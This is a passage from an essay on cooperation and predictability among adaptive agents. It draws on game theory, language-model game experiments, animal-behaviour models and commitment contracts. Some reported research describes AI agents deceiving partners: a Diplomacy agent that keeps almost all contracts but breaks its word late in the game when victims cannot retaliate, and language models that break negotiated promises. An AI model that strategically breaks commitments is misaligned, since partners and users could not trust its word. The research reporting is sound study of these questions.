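where *p*(*g*) is the probability the agent gives to strategy *g*. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of one strategy and gives the rest to another loses at most 0.18. At 99 per cent it loses at most 0.02. As the agent becomes certain, the loss disappears, and Kang proves that play then comes close to an equilibrium and stays there.

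The proof assumes that the agent chooses from a finite list of strategies that includes its partner's real one, and that the wrong strategies keep making noticeably different predictions from the right one as the game goes on. The bakery's agent could therefore tell a punishing mill from a tolerant one only if someone occasionally paid late.

Kang avoids Nachbar's problem by following Thomas Norman, who showed in 2022 that players need to predict well only along the path play actually takes. The theorem still excludes games in which every player would do worse by announcing its move and letting the others respond than under the harshest treatment the others could impose. Matching pennies is excluded because announcing a move guarantees a loss, while a player who tosses a fair coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does. In the invoice dispute, announcing that you will insist wins the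 whole sum. The theorem therefore applies where at least one player would do no worse by announcing its move than under that treatment, which includes all three of the bakery's games.

Kang also tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. Two copies played each other in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, with 20 matches per game and 200 rounds per match. Kang measured how often both players' moves fitted some equilibrium in rounds 161 to 180. When the model simply chose a move, it scored between 60 and 65 per cent in three games and zero in the other two. When it first predicted its partner's next move, the method that had helped GPT-4 take turns, it scored 100 per cent in all five. When it sampled a strategy for its partner and simulated 20 rounds ahead, it scored between 88 and 100 per cent.

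The zeros are hard to reconcile with Kang's conclusion that models reach stable equilibria "intrinsically", because the successful setup combined the model with a procedure that made it predict before acting. Mutual defection also counts as an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so a perfect score doesn't mean the agents cooperated.

In a second experiment, Kang told each agent to "strongly expect" its partner to follow a particular cooperative strategy, such as cooperating until the first defection. With the simulation method, the agents kept to the cooperative path at least 92 per cent of the time in every game. With one-step prediction they did so only in the prisoner's dilemma, and without either method they never did. When agents also had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results, the simulation method's scores fell to between 71 and 81 per cent in four of the games. This is good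 evidence that agents with the right expectations can sustain cooperation. But Kang wrote those expectations into the prompt, and in a real market each agent would have to get them from somewhere else.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues address the grain-of-truth problem directly. In their theory, an agent is part of the world it predicts, whereas most theories place it outside. The agent therefore predicts its own actions along with everything else, and can treat those actions as evidence about what similar agents will do.

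This changes the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the bakery's agent believes that, whichever choice it makes, the mill's agent will make the same one with probability *s*. With the payoffs in the bakery's table, cooperating earns 3*s* on average and defecting earns *s* + 5(1 − *s*), so cooperating is better if *s* is above 5/7. If the two agents are identical copies, *s* could be close to 1.

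Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the bakery's choice doesn't cause the mill's. Whatever the mill does, they say, the bakery earns more by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would most like to learn you had taken. They argue that an agent that knows it resembles its partner ignores information if it treats their choices as independent.

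They then define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best given how similar the agents really are, and a *subjective* version, in which each policy is best given what the agent believes about the similarity. They prove that agents with a grain of truth come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but reach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. For example, a bakery might cooperate because it falsely believes that the mill's agent resembles its own, and never do anything that would correct the belief.

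To supply the grain of truth, they prove that a predictor exists that can reason consistently about worlds containing other agents that use the same predictor. This predictor provides the list that already contains its own best responses. It covers every world that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. Two similar agents take less code to describe than two different ones, so the predictor expects some similarity between agents from the start.

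If the proof is right, agents like these can in principle predict each other. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a superintelligence that can predict everything except the response to its own deployment, but the embedded agent doesn't have that limitation. Their criticism therefore applies better to how developers train systems now. Still, no real computer could run the ideal predictor exactly, and we can infer little from its existence about how well a practical approximation would do.

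### Which assumptions real agents meet

All the positive results require the agent to have a fixed strategy. An agent that learns only from its context comes close to meeting this requirement. A new model version or retraining like Composer's violates it, unless the partner had already allowed for whatever the developer would do next.

The agents see less of each other's histories than the theorems require. Kang's main theorem assumes that both sides see every move. The extension to private payoffs assumes that what each side has seen in private eventually stops affecting its public behavior. The bakery's agent breaks that assumption whenever it reads its notes about a late lorry or another supplier. Geng and colleagues' debate experiments suggest that this is not a minor exception.

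Nobody has shown that language models' expectations include their partners' actual strategies. The models can pick up simple patterns, as GPT-4 did when its partner alternated between moves. But GPT-4 didn't act on its predictions without being prompted to, so it met the requirement to learn but not to respond well.

As Meulemans and colleagues point out, language models look more like embedded agents than most programs do, because they are trained to predict whole conversations, including their own side. However, the models Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted their own behaviour poorly, and the average behaviour of other models was a better guide. This is some evidence that similar agents behave similarly, but the models don't seem to make good use of this similarity.

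The theorems also guarantee accurate predictions only eventually. Kang started scoring at round 161. Two agents that traded every second would reach that round in under three minutes, but the bakery and the mill, at one deal a week, would need just over three years. By comparison, OpenAI will have kept its August 2025 version of GPT-5 running for about 16 months.

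## When being predictable pays: evidence from animal behaviour

The theorems about learning cover whether agents can come to predict each other, but not whether an agent benefits from being easy to predict. That second question matters for the claim that cooperation needs prediction. Biologists have studied it because many animals behave more predictably than they seem to have reason to.

Wolf (2009), in *Adaptive Individual Differences*, gives several examples of individual animals behaving consistently over time. A great tit that explores a strange object faster than other birds is usually still faster several weeks later. Male sticklebacks that attack intruders most fiercely remain the fiercest throughout the breeding season and tend to be bolder towards predators outside it. Behaviour is much easier to change than a beak or a fin, so a stickleback that adjusted its aggression to each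 intruder ought to do better than one that is always fierce.

Rigidity has costs. *Evolutionary emergence of responsive and unresponsive personalities* (Wolf, van Doorn and Weissing, 2008) describes how some rats and mice quickly settle into a routine in a maze and then do badly when the layout changes, while others keep paying attention and do well. Yet *Individuals that are consistent in risk-taking benefit during collective foraging* (Ioannou and Dall, 2016) cites an estimate that lasting differences between individuals account for 37 per cent of the variation in behaviour across a wide range of species.

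### Why flexible animals don't take over

Some animals stay inflexible partly because flexibility becomes less valuable as more animals adopt it. In one of Wolf and colleagues' examples, animals choose between two patches of food, and which patch is better varies from day to day. If only one animal checks before choosing, it eats about 50 per cent more than the rest. But as more animals check, they crowd into the better patch until it is no better than the other one. If checking uses up the equivalent of a fifth of an average day's food, the population settles with 32 per cent of animals checking.

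Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube (2025), in *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli*, find a similar mixture when one food source is steady and the other varies. Suppose the variable source holds twice as much as the steady one on good days and half as much on bad days. If there are many birds and checking takes almost no effort, a third of them always go to the steady source, a third always go to the variable one, and a third check before choosing. Every bird then eats as much as the others on both good and bad days.

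No animal in these two models benefits from being predictable. A bird could be rigid on Monday and flexible on Tuesday and eat just as well, so both models need a further assumption to explain why individuals stay the same. Wolf and colleagues assume that animals that have checked before can do it more easily, and Cavailles and colleagues assume small, lasting differences between individuals, for example in their bodies. A mixture of rigid and flexible animals is therefore not, by itself, evidence that being predictable is beneficial.

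### How responsive partners make consistency pay

Predictability becomes valuable when others react to it. Wolf's thesis contains a model of this, developed with van Doorn and Weissing and published in 2011. It covers games like the bakery's invoice dispute, in which each action does best against the other one. Biologists call insisting "hawk" and giving way "dove". In the model's simulations the prize is worth 0.3 and losing a fight costs 1, which gives an individual these payoffs:

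| | Partner plays hawk | Partner plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Plays hawk | −0.35 | 0.30 |
| Plays dove | 0 | 0.15 |

The model repeatedly pairs individuals at random. At first every individual is unresponsive, meaning that it plays hawk with some fixed probability *p* whoever it meets. The population evolves until hawk and dove earn the same, which happens when individuals play hawk 30 per cent of the time on average. That average could also come from 30 per cent of individuals always playing hawk and the rest always playing dove, but such consistency didn't last without anyone to respond to it. Even when Wolf started a simulation with that mixture, the population drifted towards individuals that each played hawk about 30 per cent of the time.

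Wolf then adds responsive individuals. Before each encounter, a responsive individual finds out what its partner did in the partner's previous encounter. It plays dove if the partner played hawk, and hawk if the partner played dove. Finding out reduces its payoff by *c* per encounter.

Whether responding is worth this cost depends on how much the others differ. Against a partner with probability *p*, hawk earns δ(0.3 − *p*) more than dove. Here δ is the sum of two gains, 0.15 from playing hawk instead of dove against a dove and 0.35 from playing dove instead of hawk against a hawk, so it is 0.5. The responsive individual plays hawk with probability 1 − *p* against this partner, so it plays hawk more often against the partners where hawk pays better. Averaged over the whole population, its advantage over an unresponsive individual is:

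δ Var(*p*) − *c*

Responsive individuals therefore spread when the variance of *p* is greater than *c*/δ. Suppose half the population plays hawk 20 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent. The variance is then 0.01, and a responsive individual earns an extra 0.005 per encounter before subtracting *c*. This is about 5 per cent of the average payoff of 0.105, and it requires only one look at each partner's past behaviour. In the simulations, mutation and chance produced enough variation for responsive individuals to spread.

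Responsive individuals can't take over the whole population, though. If every individual is responsive, each ends up playing hawk half the time, and the average payoff is only 0.025, minus what is lost by responding. An individual that always played hawk would get 0.3 in every encounter, because every partner would see its record and give way.

The payoff of an unresponsive individual against a responsive partner is 0.5*p*² − 0.2*p*. This curve sags in the middle, so the best places to be are at its ends:

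| Chance of playing hawk | Payoff against a partner that plays hawk 30% of the time | Payoff against a responsive partner |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.105 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.105 | −0.015 |
| 50% | 0.105 | 0.025 |
| Always | 0.105 | 0.3 |

The individual that plays hawk 30 per cent of the time does badly because its past behaviour misleads its partners. After it plays dove, the next responsive partner plays hawk, and three times in ten they fight, which a rigid dove would avoid. After it plays hawk, the next responsive partner plays dove, but seven times in ten the individual plays dove too and gets only half the prize.

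Wolf proves that the only stable population contains responsive individuals, rigid hawks and rigid doves. *The evolution of animal 'personalities'* (Weissing, Wolf and van Doorn, 2010) describes the process as a positive feedback in which animals benefit from watching consistent individuals, and this watching in turn makes consistency advantageous.

### Predictability can coerce as well as coordinate

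The rigid hawk earns 0.3 by making its partner yield. Yielding is the partner's best reply, even though it earns the partner nothing. The hawk therefore benefits greatly from being predictable, but most people wouldn't call the result cooperation.

The whole population also ends up worse off. If responding barely reduces an individual's payoff, Wolf's equations reach equilibrium with about 44 per cent of individuals always playing hawk, 11 per cent always playing dove and 45 per cent responding. Compared with a population in which nobody responds, the share of encounters that end in a fight rises from 9 per cent to about 27 per cent, because rigid hawks keep meeting each other and responsive individuals often misjudge one another. The average payoff falls from 0.105 to about 0.017, even though each individual does the best it can given what the others do.

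The result would be different in another of Wolf's games, in which two animals search the same patch for food. Each can search quickly and superficially or slowly and thoroughly. If both methods are equally good, each animal earns 1 when they choose different methods and 0.5 when they choose the same one. Two animals that choose at random average 0.75 each. If one animal is rigid and its partner is responsive, they earn 1 each, so the rigid animal's predictability helps them both.

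The snowdrift game falls in between. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and both can get home if either digs. If getting home is worth 4 points and digging takes away 2, they get 3 each by sharing the work. A driver known for always digging gets 2 with a responsive partner, who stays in the car. One known for never digging gets 4 because the partner has to do all the work, so being predictable is most rewarding for a driver who never digs.

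Wolf's model doesn't apply to the bakery's other two games. In the delivery-day game, matching is best, so habits form without anyone having to evolve a response to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a predictable response to defection helps, like the punishing mill's. Being predictable therefore means something different in each game, and "cooperation needs prediction" is too simple a general rule.

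### Trust and the cost of checking

McNamara, Stephens and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, found a similar feedback in a game where one player decides whether to trust another. If the first player refuses, both earn *s*. If it trusts, the second player can cooperate, so that both earn *r*, or cheat, so that the second earns 1 and the first earns nothing. Both earn more from cooperation than from refusal, but the second player earns the most by cheating. When the first player knows nothing about the second, it expects to be cheated and never trusts, so both earn *s*.

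They then let the first player pay *c* to check what the second did in the past. Suppose it can see one past decision, and that trusting everyone and trusting nobody would earn it the same. Checking is then worthwhile if:

Var(*p*) > *c*/*r*

Here *p* is a second player's chance of cooperating. This is the same condition as Wolf's, with *r* in place of δ. If *r* is 0.6 and checking lowers the payoff by 0.005, the condition holds only if the standard deviation of trustworthiness exceeds about 9 percentage points.

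In simulations with these values, low and moderate mutation rates produced too little variety to make checking worthwhile, and the most common level of trustworthiness was zero. At a high mutation rate, some players began to check, and trustworthiness rose. Variety matters because a partner has no reason to spend resources checking someone who is like everyone else, and without checks, honesty isn't rewarded.

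However, checking doesn't always make perfect honesty the best strategy. Against a partner that looks at one past decision, a player does best by cooperating with probability (1 − *s*)/(2(1 − *r*)), up to a maximum of 1. When *s* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.6, this is 87.5 per cent, because the player gains more by cheating one time in eight than it loses from the small drop in trust.

When players could see two past decisions, the population sometimes split into a group that always cheated and a fairly trustworthy group that was less consistent and therefore less predictable. With other settings, the population cycled. When most players were honest, it was safe to trust without checking, so cheats spread. Players then stopped trusting, until honesty became advantageous again. One cycle took nearly 2,000 generations in the example that McNamara and colleagues show.

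*Recent models for adaptive personality differences* (2010) describes the same process in several models. A little variety in behaviour makes it worth monitoring others, and the monitoring changes which behaviour works best. McNamara and colleagues suggest this process could explain why people in economic experiments differ so much in how trusting and trustworthy they are. That's plausible, but the differences could have other causes, such as upbringing.

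### Parents who adjust to each other

In those models each player acts once per encounter, but two birds feeding the same chicks can keep adjusting to each other all day. Each would prefer the other to do more of the work. *Incorporating rules for responding into evolutionary games* (McNamara, Gasson and Houston, 1999) therefore argues that biologists should ask which rules for responding are stable, instead of which levels of effort. It shows that the effort each animal ends up making isn't the best reply to the other's effort.

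For example, suppose two parents make a total effort of T. Each parent gains 12T − T² from the chicks and loses *x*² through its own effort *x*. If each has to fix its effort without reacting to the other, the stable level is 2 each, which gives each parent a net benefit of 28.

Now suppose each parent makes up a share *k* of any shortfall in the other's effort. Working harder then achieves less, because the partner eases off. An extra unit of effort raises the total by only 1 − *k*, so a parent keeps working only until:

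(12 − 2T)(1 − *k*) = 2*x*

The left side is the added benefit from a little more effort, and the right side is the added loss. The rule is a best reply to itself only if *k* is about 0.38. Each parent then makes an effort of about 1.66 and gets a payoff of about 26. The chicks get less food and both parents do worse than they would if neither could respond to the other, even though each parent's rule is perfectly predictable.

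If each parent instead matched the other's effort, a parent that did less would lose some of its partner's effort as well as its own. The best level for both would be 2.4, and each would earn 28.8. *Stability in negotiation games and the emergence of cooperation* (2003) describes how evolution can produce negotiating rules that mostly reach cooperative outcomes with each other but become more guarded with an exploiter. So an agent that adjusts to its partner can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on how it responds. For example, a purchasing agent that quietly covers for a supplier's failures teaches the supplier that failing has few consequences.

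### Consistent fish and sociable crocodiles

These models show that predictability could be beneficial. Ioannou and Dall tested whether consistency benefits real animals, using 36 three-spined sticklebacks. Each fish began in a dark refuge and had to cross an open tank to reach food. They tested every fish twice alone, twice in a pair and twice in a group of four. They measured boldness by how soon a fish left the refuge when alone, and consistency by how similar its two times were. Boldness and consistency were unrelated (correlation −0.06), so the researchers could separate their effects.

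In pairs, the more consistent fish was more likely to leave first, even after accounting for boldness, and it ate a larger share of the food. It seems to have eaten more because it led, since consistency no longer had a clear effect on how much a fish ate after accounting for which fish left first.

When a consistent fish didn't leave the refuge first, it followed quickly whether its partner was bold or shy. It was also less likely to set off on its own if the leader turned back. The researchers had expected consistent fish to be poor followers, because an animal that pays little attention to others should be both steady and hard to lead. A fish that behaves steadily when alone can evidently still respond to company, which doesn't fit the model's division between rigid and responsive types.

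The evidence is fairly weak. Two trials are very few for measuring how consistent a fish is. The effects of consistency on leading and on food each had a *p*-value of 0.03, so results at least that strong would appear about three times in a hundred if consistency made no difference. The researchers also ran many tests, which makes it more likely that some of their results arose by chance. In groups of four, a fish had to be both bold and consistent to be the likely leader, and consistency had no clear effect on food. The study also didn't test whether the other fish predicted anything, so consistent fish may have done well for some other reason, such as being less easily startled.

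*Active crocodiles are less sociable* (2024) found that more sociable crocodiles varied less in their sociability, with a correlation of −0.56. There was no such link for activity (0.01). We would expect this pattern if predictability were especially useful in company. But crocodiles that stayed closer to one site also varied less in how close they stayed (−0.66), and an animal that rarely goes anywhere may simply have less room to vary.

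There is no general rule across species about which animals are predictable. In *Phylogenetic meta-analysis reveals system-specific behavioural type–behavioural predictability correlations*, Horváth, Garamszegi and Herczeg (2023) combined 93 results from 58 studies of 44 species, all with at least six measurements of each animal. They tested whether an animal's average activity or boldness was related to how much its behaviour varied after accounting for conditions.

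The average correlation was −0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.56 to 0.45. (These figures are on a transformed scale that is close to ordinary correlations when they are small.) Two-thirds of the individual results were clearly different from zero, but they pointed in both directions and partly cancelled out in the average. Bold hermit crabs were more predictable than shy ones, for example, but bold rock agamas, a kind of lizard, were less so. The average strength, ignoring direction, was 0.58, compared with 0.13 in simulations where the two traits were unrelated.

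Horváth and colleagues conclude that local conditions probably determine whether boldness and predictability go together. The data are consistent with that, but they include no measure of how well the predictable animals did, so they can't show that predictability itself was an advantage. They suggest that a partner can't judge an animal's predictability from how bold it looks.

### When it is safer to be unpredictable

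A predator also benefits from predicting its prey. Horváth and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Briffa in which hermit crabs became less predictable when at risk of predation. Suppose a rabbit's burrow has two exits, and a fox waits at whichever one the rabbit used last. A rabbit that uses the left exit with probability *p* escapes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). It never escapes if it always uses the left exit, but it escapes 18 per cent of the time at *p* = 0.9 and half the time at *p* = 0.5. This is the reverse of the hawk-dove curve, because the rabbit does best in the middle. Strictly alternating between exits would always work against this fox, but not against one that had noticed the pattern, which would catch the rabbit every time.

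Predictability benefits an agent when the other side's best reply to a correct prediction leaves the agent better off than what the other side would have done without the prediction. The rigid hawk benefits because its partner's best reply is to give way. The rabbit is worse off if the fox predicts its escape, because the fox's best reply is to be at the right exit.

Predation doesn't always favour erratic prey, though. Horváth and colleagues point out that a single large departure from its usual behaviour could kill an animal that habitually takes risks. Such an animal may need to be consistent to avoid mistakes, whether or not another animal is trying to predict it.

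When the bakery haggles, a seller can exploit its predictability, as a fox can exploit its prey's. Suppose a sack of flour is worth £20 to the bakery and costs the mill £14 to produce. If the mill knows that the bakery's agent accepts any price up to £20, it will charge £20 and keep the whole gain of £6. Now suppose the agent's chance of accepting falls linearly from 100% at £14 to zero at £20. The mill does best by asking £17, which the agent accepts half the time. The bakery then gains an average of £1.50 for each sack it tries to buy, instead of nothing.

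But the mill's average gain drops from £6 to £1.50, and half the trades that would have benefited both sides never happen. Unpredictability protects the bakery by destroying half the value of the deal. The bakery would do much better if it could convince the mill that its agent would never pay more than £15. Any agent can claim that, though, so the bakery needs some kind of commitment to make the claim believable.

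### From animals to designed agents

The algebra in these models doesn't depend on genes. If developers copy whichever settings earn the most, or train agents with rewards from dealing with other agents, successful policies will spread in much the same way. The condition that determines when to check a partner's record also applies to software. In the invoice dispute, δ is 3, so a check that lowers the payoff by 0.03 is worthwhile if the variance in how often partners insist is above 0.01. Agents can read records with very little effort, so checking should be worthwhile even when partners differ only slightly.

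They do seem to differ, as Liu and colleagues' seven models did when they had no history to use. If most businesses used the same model with similar instructions, checking would reveal less, and McNamara and colleagues' results suggest that honesty might then be less beneficial. Different instructions and notes would restore some of the variety.

The rigid hawk is the most worrying parallel for AI agents, because it can exploit any adaptable agent that backs down from partners with a record of insisting. Competing owners would have good reason to deploy hawks, as Hadfield and Koh feared. A company that runs agents on both sides of a market could avoid this by choosing the agents' settings based on their joint results, which natural selection can't do. Owners can also choose rules like matching a partner's effort, without waiting for them to evolve.

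Past behaviour is a much weaker guide to software than to the animals in these models. Wolf's responsive individuals always see their partner's last encounter, even when it was with a stranger, but the mill can't see how the bakery's agent treated another supplier. The model also gives each unresponsive individual one value of *p* for life, whereas the bakery can replace its agent or rewrite its instructions within a week. An agent with a long record of paying on time may therefore earn less trust than an animal with an equally consistent record, unless its owner can show that the same policy will still be running next week.

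## Commitment: giving up options so that others can rely on you

Showing that a policy will still be in force next week helps even in plain haggling. In the flour negotiation, a sack is worth £20 to the bakery and costs the mill £14, and an unpredictable agent could avoid paying the full £20 only by letting half the deals fall through. Suppose the bakery instead signs an enforceable bet with an outsider, under which it forfeits £6 for each sack it buys at more than £15. Flour at £16 would cost it £22, so a mill that knows about the bet will sell at £15. Every deal goes through, and the bakery gains £5 a sack instead of an average of £1.50.

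The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and bets an outsider $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. He wins the negotiation because the seller can see that he has made paying more a worse option for himself. If the seller didn't know about the bet, it would only restrict the buyer. Even if the seller does know, the bet can fail, because the seller might offer the outsider a small sum to cancel it. The outsider has good reason to accept, since he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

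The bet only moves money from the seller to the buyer, but other commitments create gains that neither side could get otherwise. Schelling points out that the law gives companies a "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody could rely on its promises.

### When partners foresee the change of mind

A government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, its best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People who foresee this build the houses, and the government ends up paying for flood defences it never wanted. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, use this example to explain what economists now call time inconsistency: a plan that is best today may stop being best once others have acted on it. If people believed the government when it announced that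 it would never build levees, the announcement could keep the plain empty, but they know that the government will reconsider.

Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, a government can reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster than people expect. People learn to expect this, so the country ends up with more inflation and just as much unemployment.

The government in these examples weighs the future correctly at every step, and it need not be greedy. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. People need only some idea of how policy responds to events, not a perfect forecast.

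On the flood plain, the government's adaptation does harm because the residents predict it well enough. This differs from the argument that adaptability reduces cooperation, where an agent's adaptation does harm because partners can't predict it.

### What flexibility costs the bakery

The same thing can happen between the bakery and the mill. Suppose the mill sends flour each week before the bakery has paid. The mill gains 2 if the bakery pays on time and loses 6 if it withholds payment. In a normal week, the bakery prefers to pay on time, which earns it 3. In a share *q* of weeks, the bakery is short of cash, so it loses 1 by paying on time and earns 4 by withholding. If the mill sends nothing, both get 0. The mill can't tell in advance which kind of week it will be.

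If the bakery is free to withhold, the mill gains 2(1 − *q*) − 6*q* on average, or 2 − 8*q*, so the mill will send flour only if *q* is at most 0.25. A flexible bakery that the mill trusts earns 3 + *q*, while one that has committed to paying earns 3 − 4*q*.

When *q* is 0.1, a flexible bakery earns 3.1 and a committed one earns 2.6. When *q* is 0.3, the mill refuses to deal with a flexible bakery, so the bakery never gets to use its freedom to withhold and earns nothing. A committed bakery still earns 1.8.

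Learning can push an agent over this threshold. If the bakery's agent discovers more profitable uses for spare cash, *q* might rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Once the mill understands what has changed, the bakery's earnings drop from 3.1 to zero, even though each discovery looked like an improvement.

Even when *q* is 0.1, a binding commitment could leave both better off. It would cost the bakery 0.5 a week and benefit the mill by 0.8, so the mill could pay the bakery 0.65 for it. This works because withholding costs the mill more (8) than it gains the bakery (5).

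### How much freedom to keep

A full commitment may be too rigid for an agent that expects to learn something useful later. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study this trade-off in a person dividing money between spending now, *c*, and saving, *k*. Looking ahead, the person values the result at:

θU(*c*) + W(*k*)

U and W are the benefits of spending and saving, and θ is how pressing the person's needs turn out to be. When the time comes to choose, temptation reduces the weight on saving to β, which is less than 1:

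θU(*c*) + βW(*k*)

A rule made in advance can limit the temptation, but it can't depend on θ because only the spender knows it. If others could verify θ, a contract could set the right amount for each level of need and there would be no trade-off.

Suppose θ is either 0.8 or 1.2. Among rules that waste no money, the best one allows two levels of spending if β is above two-thirds (0.8 divided by 1.2) and only one if β is lower. The stronger the temptation compared with the variation in real needs, the less freedom the person should keep. When needs can take any value in a range, the best rule gives everyone above some level of need the same amount. Under further conditions, the best rule is a cap on spending, with complete freedom below it.

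Amador and colleagues concluded that the best rule for two levels of need never has to waste money. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected this by showing that the best rule can include waste, because a penalty that benefits nobody can still discourage people from exaggerating their needs.

This model has no partner who must decide whether to trust. It fits a business that gives an agent a budget and worries that the agent is too keen to spend. A simple answer is a cap the agent can't lift. For the mill, the lesson about needs that others can verify is more useful.

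Suppose *q* is 0.3 and a third of the bakery's bad weeks happen because the council has closed the street for roadworks. Both sides can check the council's notices, so the contract could excuse late payment in those weeks and no others. Alternatively, the mill could skip deliveries in those weeks if the notice appears early enough. A third option is to let the bakery withhold payment whenever it likes, as long as it pays the mill 8 in compensation. The weekly averages are:

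| Arrangement | Bakery | Mill |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery free to withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Full commitment to pay | 1.8 | 2 |
| Late payment excused during roadworks | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| No deliveries during roadworks | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Bakery may withhold if it pays 8 | 1.8 | 2 |

The excuse for roadworks helps the bakery at the mill's expense, but the mill still earns more than it would by refusing to trade. It would stop trading if the excuse covered more than a quarter of all weeks.

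The compensation clause gives the same averages as a full commitment because the bakery would never use it in these circumstances. But it would help if an emergency meant that paying on time left the bakery with less than −4. Nobody would have to verify the emergency, and the mill would still end up with 2. The mill therefore doesn't need to predict what the bakery's agent will do, as long as it can be sure of getting the compensation.

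### Contracts between learning agents

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues tested binding contracts on agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents could agree in advance to transfer rewards depending on what happened. In the bakery's prisoner's dilemma, such a contract might make a side that defects alone transfer 2.5 to the other. If the mill cooperated, the bakery would then earn 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If the mill defected, the bakery would earn 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating would be the better choice either way, so neither side would need to predict the other.

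Haupt and colleagues prove that if the agents can see the full state of the game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, equilibrium play produces the highest possible total reward. In their experiments, agents with contracts also learned to cooperate in more complicated settings, including a game where players gather apples that stop growing unless someone spends time cleaning a river.

These contracts don't guarantee a fair split. One agent proposes a contract and the other can only accept or refuse, so the bakery could add a signing fee of 1.99. The mill would accept, because it would keep 1.01 and mutual defection would earn it only 1. The agents also could not break a contract once they had agreed to it.

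Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, studied agreements between AI agents in a game where seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The researchers took agents that had learned to play without communicating and let pairs of them agree on their next moves. The agents simulated how the turn might go under different agreements and looked for one that helped both sides. When the agreements were binding, the negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate.

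The researchers then allowed some agents to break their agreements. Even simple deviators, which ignored their promises when choosing moves, won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their word. This advantage became much smaller when the other agents retaliated by trying to damage the position of any agent that had cheated them.

But retaliation didn't completely remove the temptation to cheat. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) reports that an agent that learned when to cheat kept more than 99.7 per cent of its contracts and still did slightly better than the agents that punished cheating. It broke its word late in the game, when it had a lot to gain and its victims could do little about it. A partner who relied on its record would have predicted nearly every move correctly but been wrong when the stakes were highest. Retaliation also hurt the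 agents that carried it out, which gave them a reason to stop.

These experiments used specialised agents, but newer studies have tested language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. All six consistently defected when they played a game only once. The study then tested repeated play, reputations, contracts and mediators as ways to increase cooperation. Contracts and mediators were the most effective, while the cooperation that came from repeated play deteriorated sharply when the models' partners varied. That is a concern for a purchasing agent with many suppliers.

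A mediator is a third party that chooses on behalf of any player who asks it to, using a rule that everyone knows. In the bakery's prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both sides if both ask, and defect for a side that asks alone. The bakery never does worse by asking. If the mill asks too, the bakery earns 3. Had the bakery not asked, the mediator would have defected for the mill, and the bakery would have earned at most 1. If the mill doesn't ask, the mediator defects for the bakery, which is the bakery's best move anyway.

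*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that negotiate their own terms. Two copies of a model had to cross a board of coloured squares, paying for each move with a chip of the same colour. Each started with chips that were mostly one colour, so they often had to promise to pay for each other's moves. When nothing enforced these promises, the models broke 32 per cent of them on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 per cent and Qwen-3-30B broke 94 per cent. Some of these failures may not have been deliberate, because the count included cases where a player had run out of chips.

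Contracts enforced by a computer program raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with these contracts and 61 per cent without a contract. But when the contract was an ordinary conversation and another model judged which moves it covered, both reached the goal in only 46 per cent of games.

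The conversational contracts covered about as many squares as the programmed ones. Both kinds usually left out some of what the players needed, so the players still had to make further trades. Players with conversational contracts proposed and accepted fewer of these, and when they turned one down, they nearly always cited the contract as a reason. An incomplete agreement can therefore be worse than none if it discourages the two sides from cooperating on whatever it leaves out. The evidence is limited because the models were not the strongest available and most played each board only once under each type of contract.

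### Committing too early

In the invoice dispute, whoever visibly commits to insisting takes the whole 4, so both sides want to commit first. Suppose they decide at the same time, and each thinks there is a chance *r* that the other will commit. Committing earns 4 − 5*r* on average. Staying flexible earns 2(1 − *r*), if two flexible sides would split the money. Committing is better if *r* is below two-thirds, the same threshold as for insisting in the original game. Being able to commit therefore only moves the dispute to an earlier stage. If each side commits two-thirds of the time, they end up in court in four cases out of nine.

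Schelling describes a similar danger for people who bargain by post. If an offer becomes binding as soon as its author signs it, two letters can cross and leave both people bound to demands that can't both be met.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how advanced AI agents might face this problem. In the model, two agents want shares of the same resource, and each eventually commits to a program, meaning a complete procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if talks fail. Time T is when each knows which program the other has chosen. After that, the agents either reach a deal or lock in incompatible demands, such as 50 per cent for one and 70 per cent for the other. If they lock in, each does what its program prescribes for failed talks, which could mean walking away or starting a conflict.

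Most of the interesting choices come before T. An agent can commit straight away, find out more about the other side, or improve its ability to make commitments. It can also commit to only part of its program. For instance, the bakery could bind its agent to treat both sides impartially but leave the exact demand open until it has seen the evidence about the invoice.

Waiting is risky too, because the other side might use the time to commit to a high demand. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might respond by closing the channel through which it would learn about such a commitment. The other side then has less reason to make one, because a commitment the agent doesn't know about can't influence it. But if both agents do this, each may commit without knowing what the other has done.

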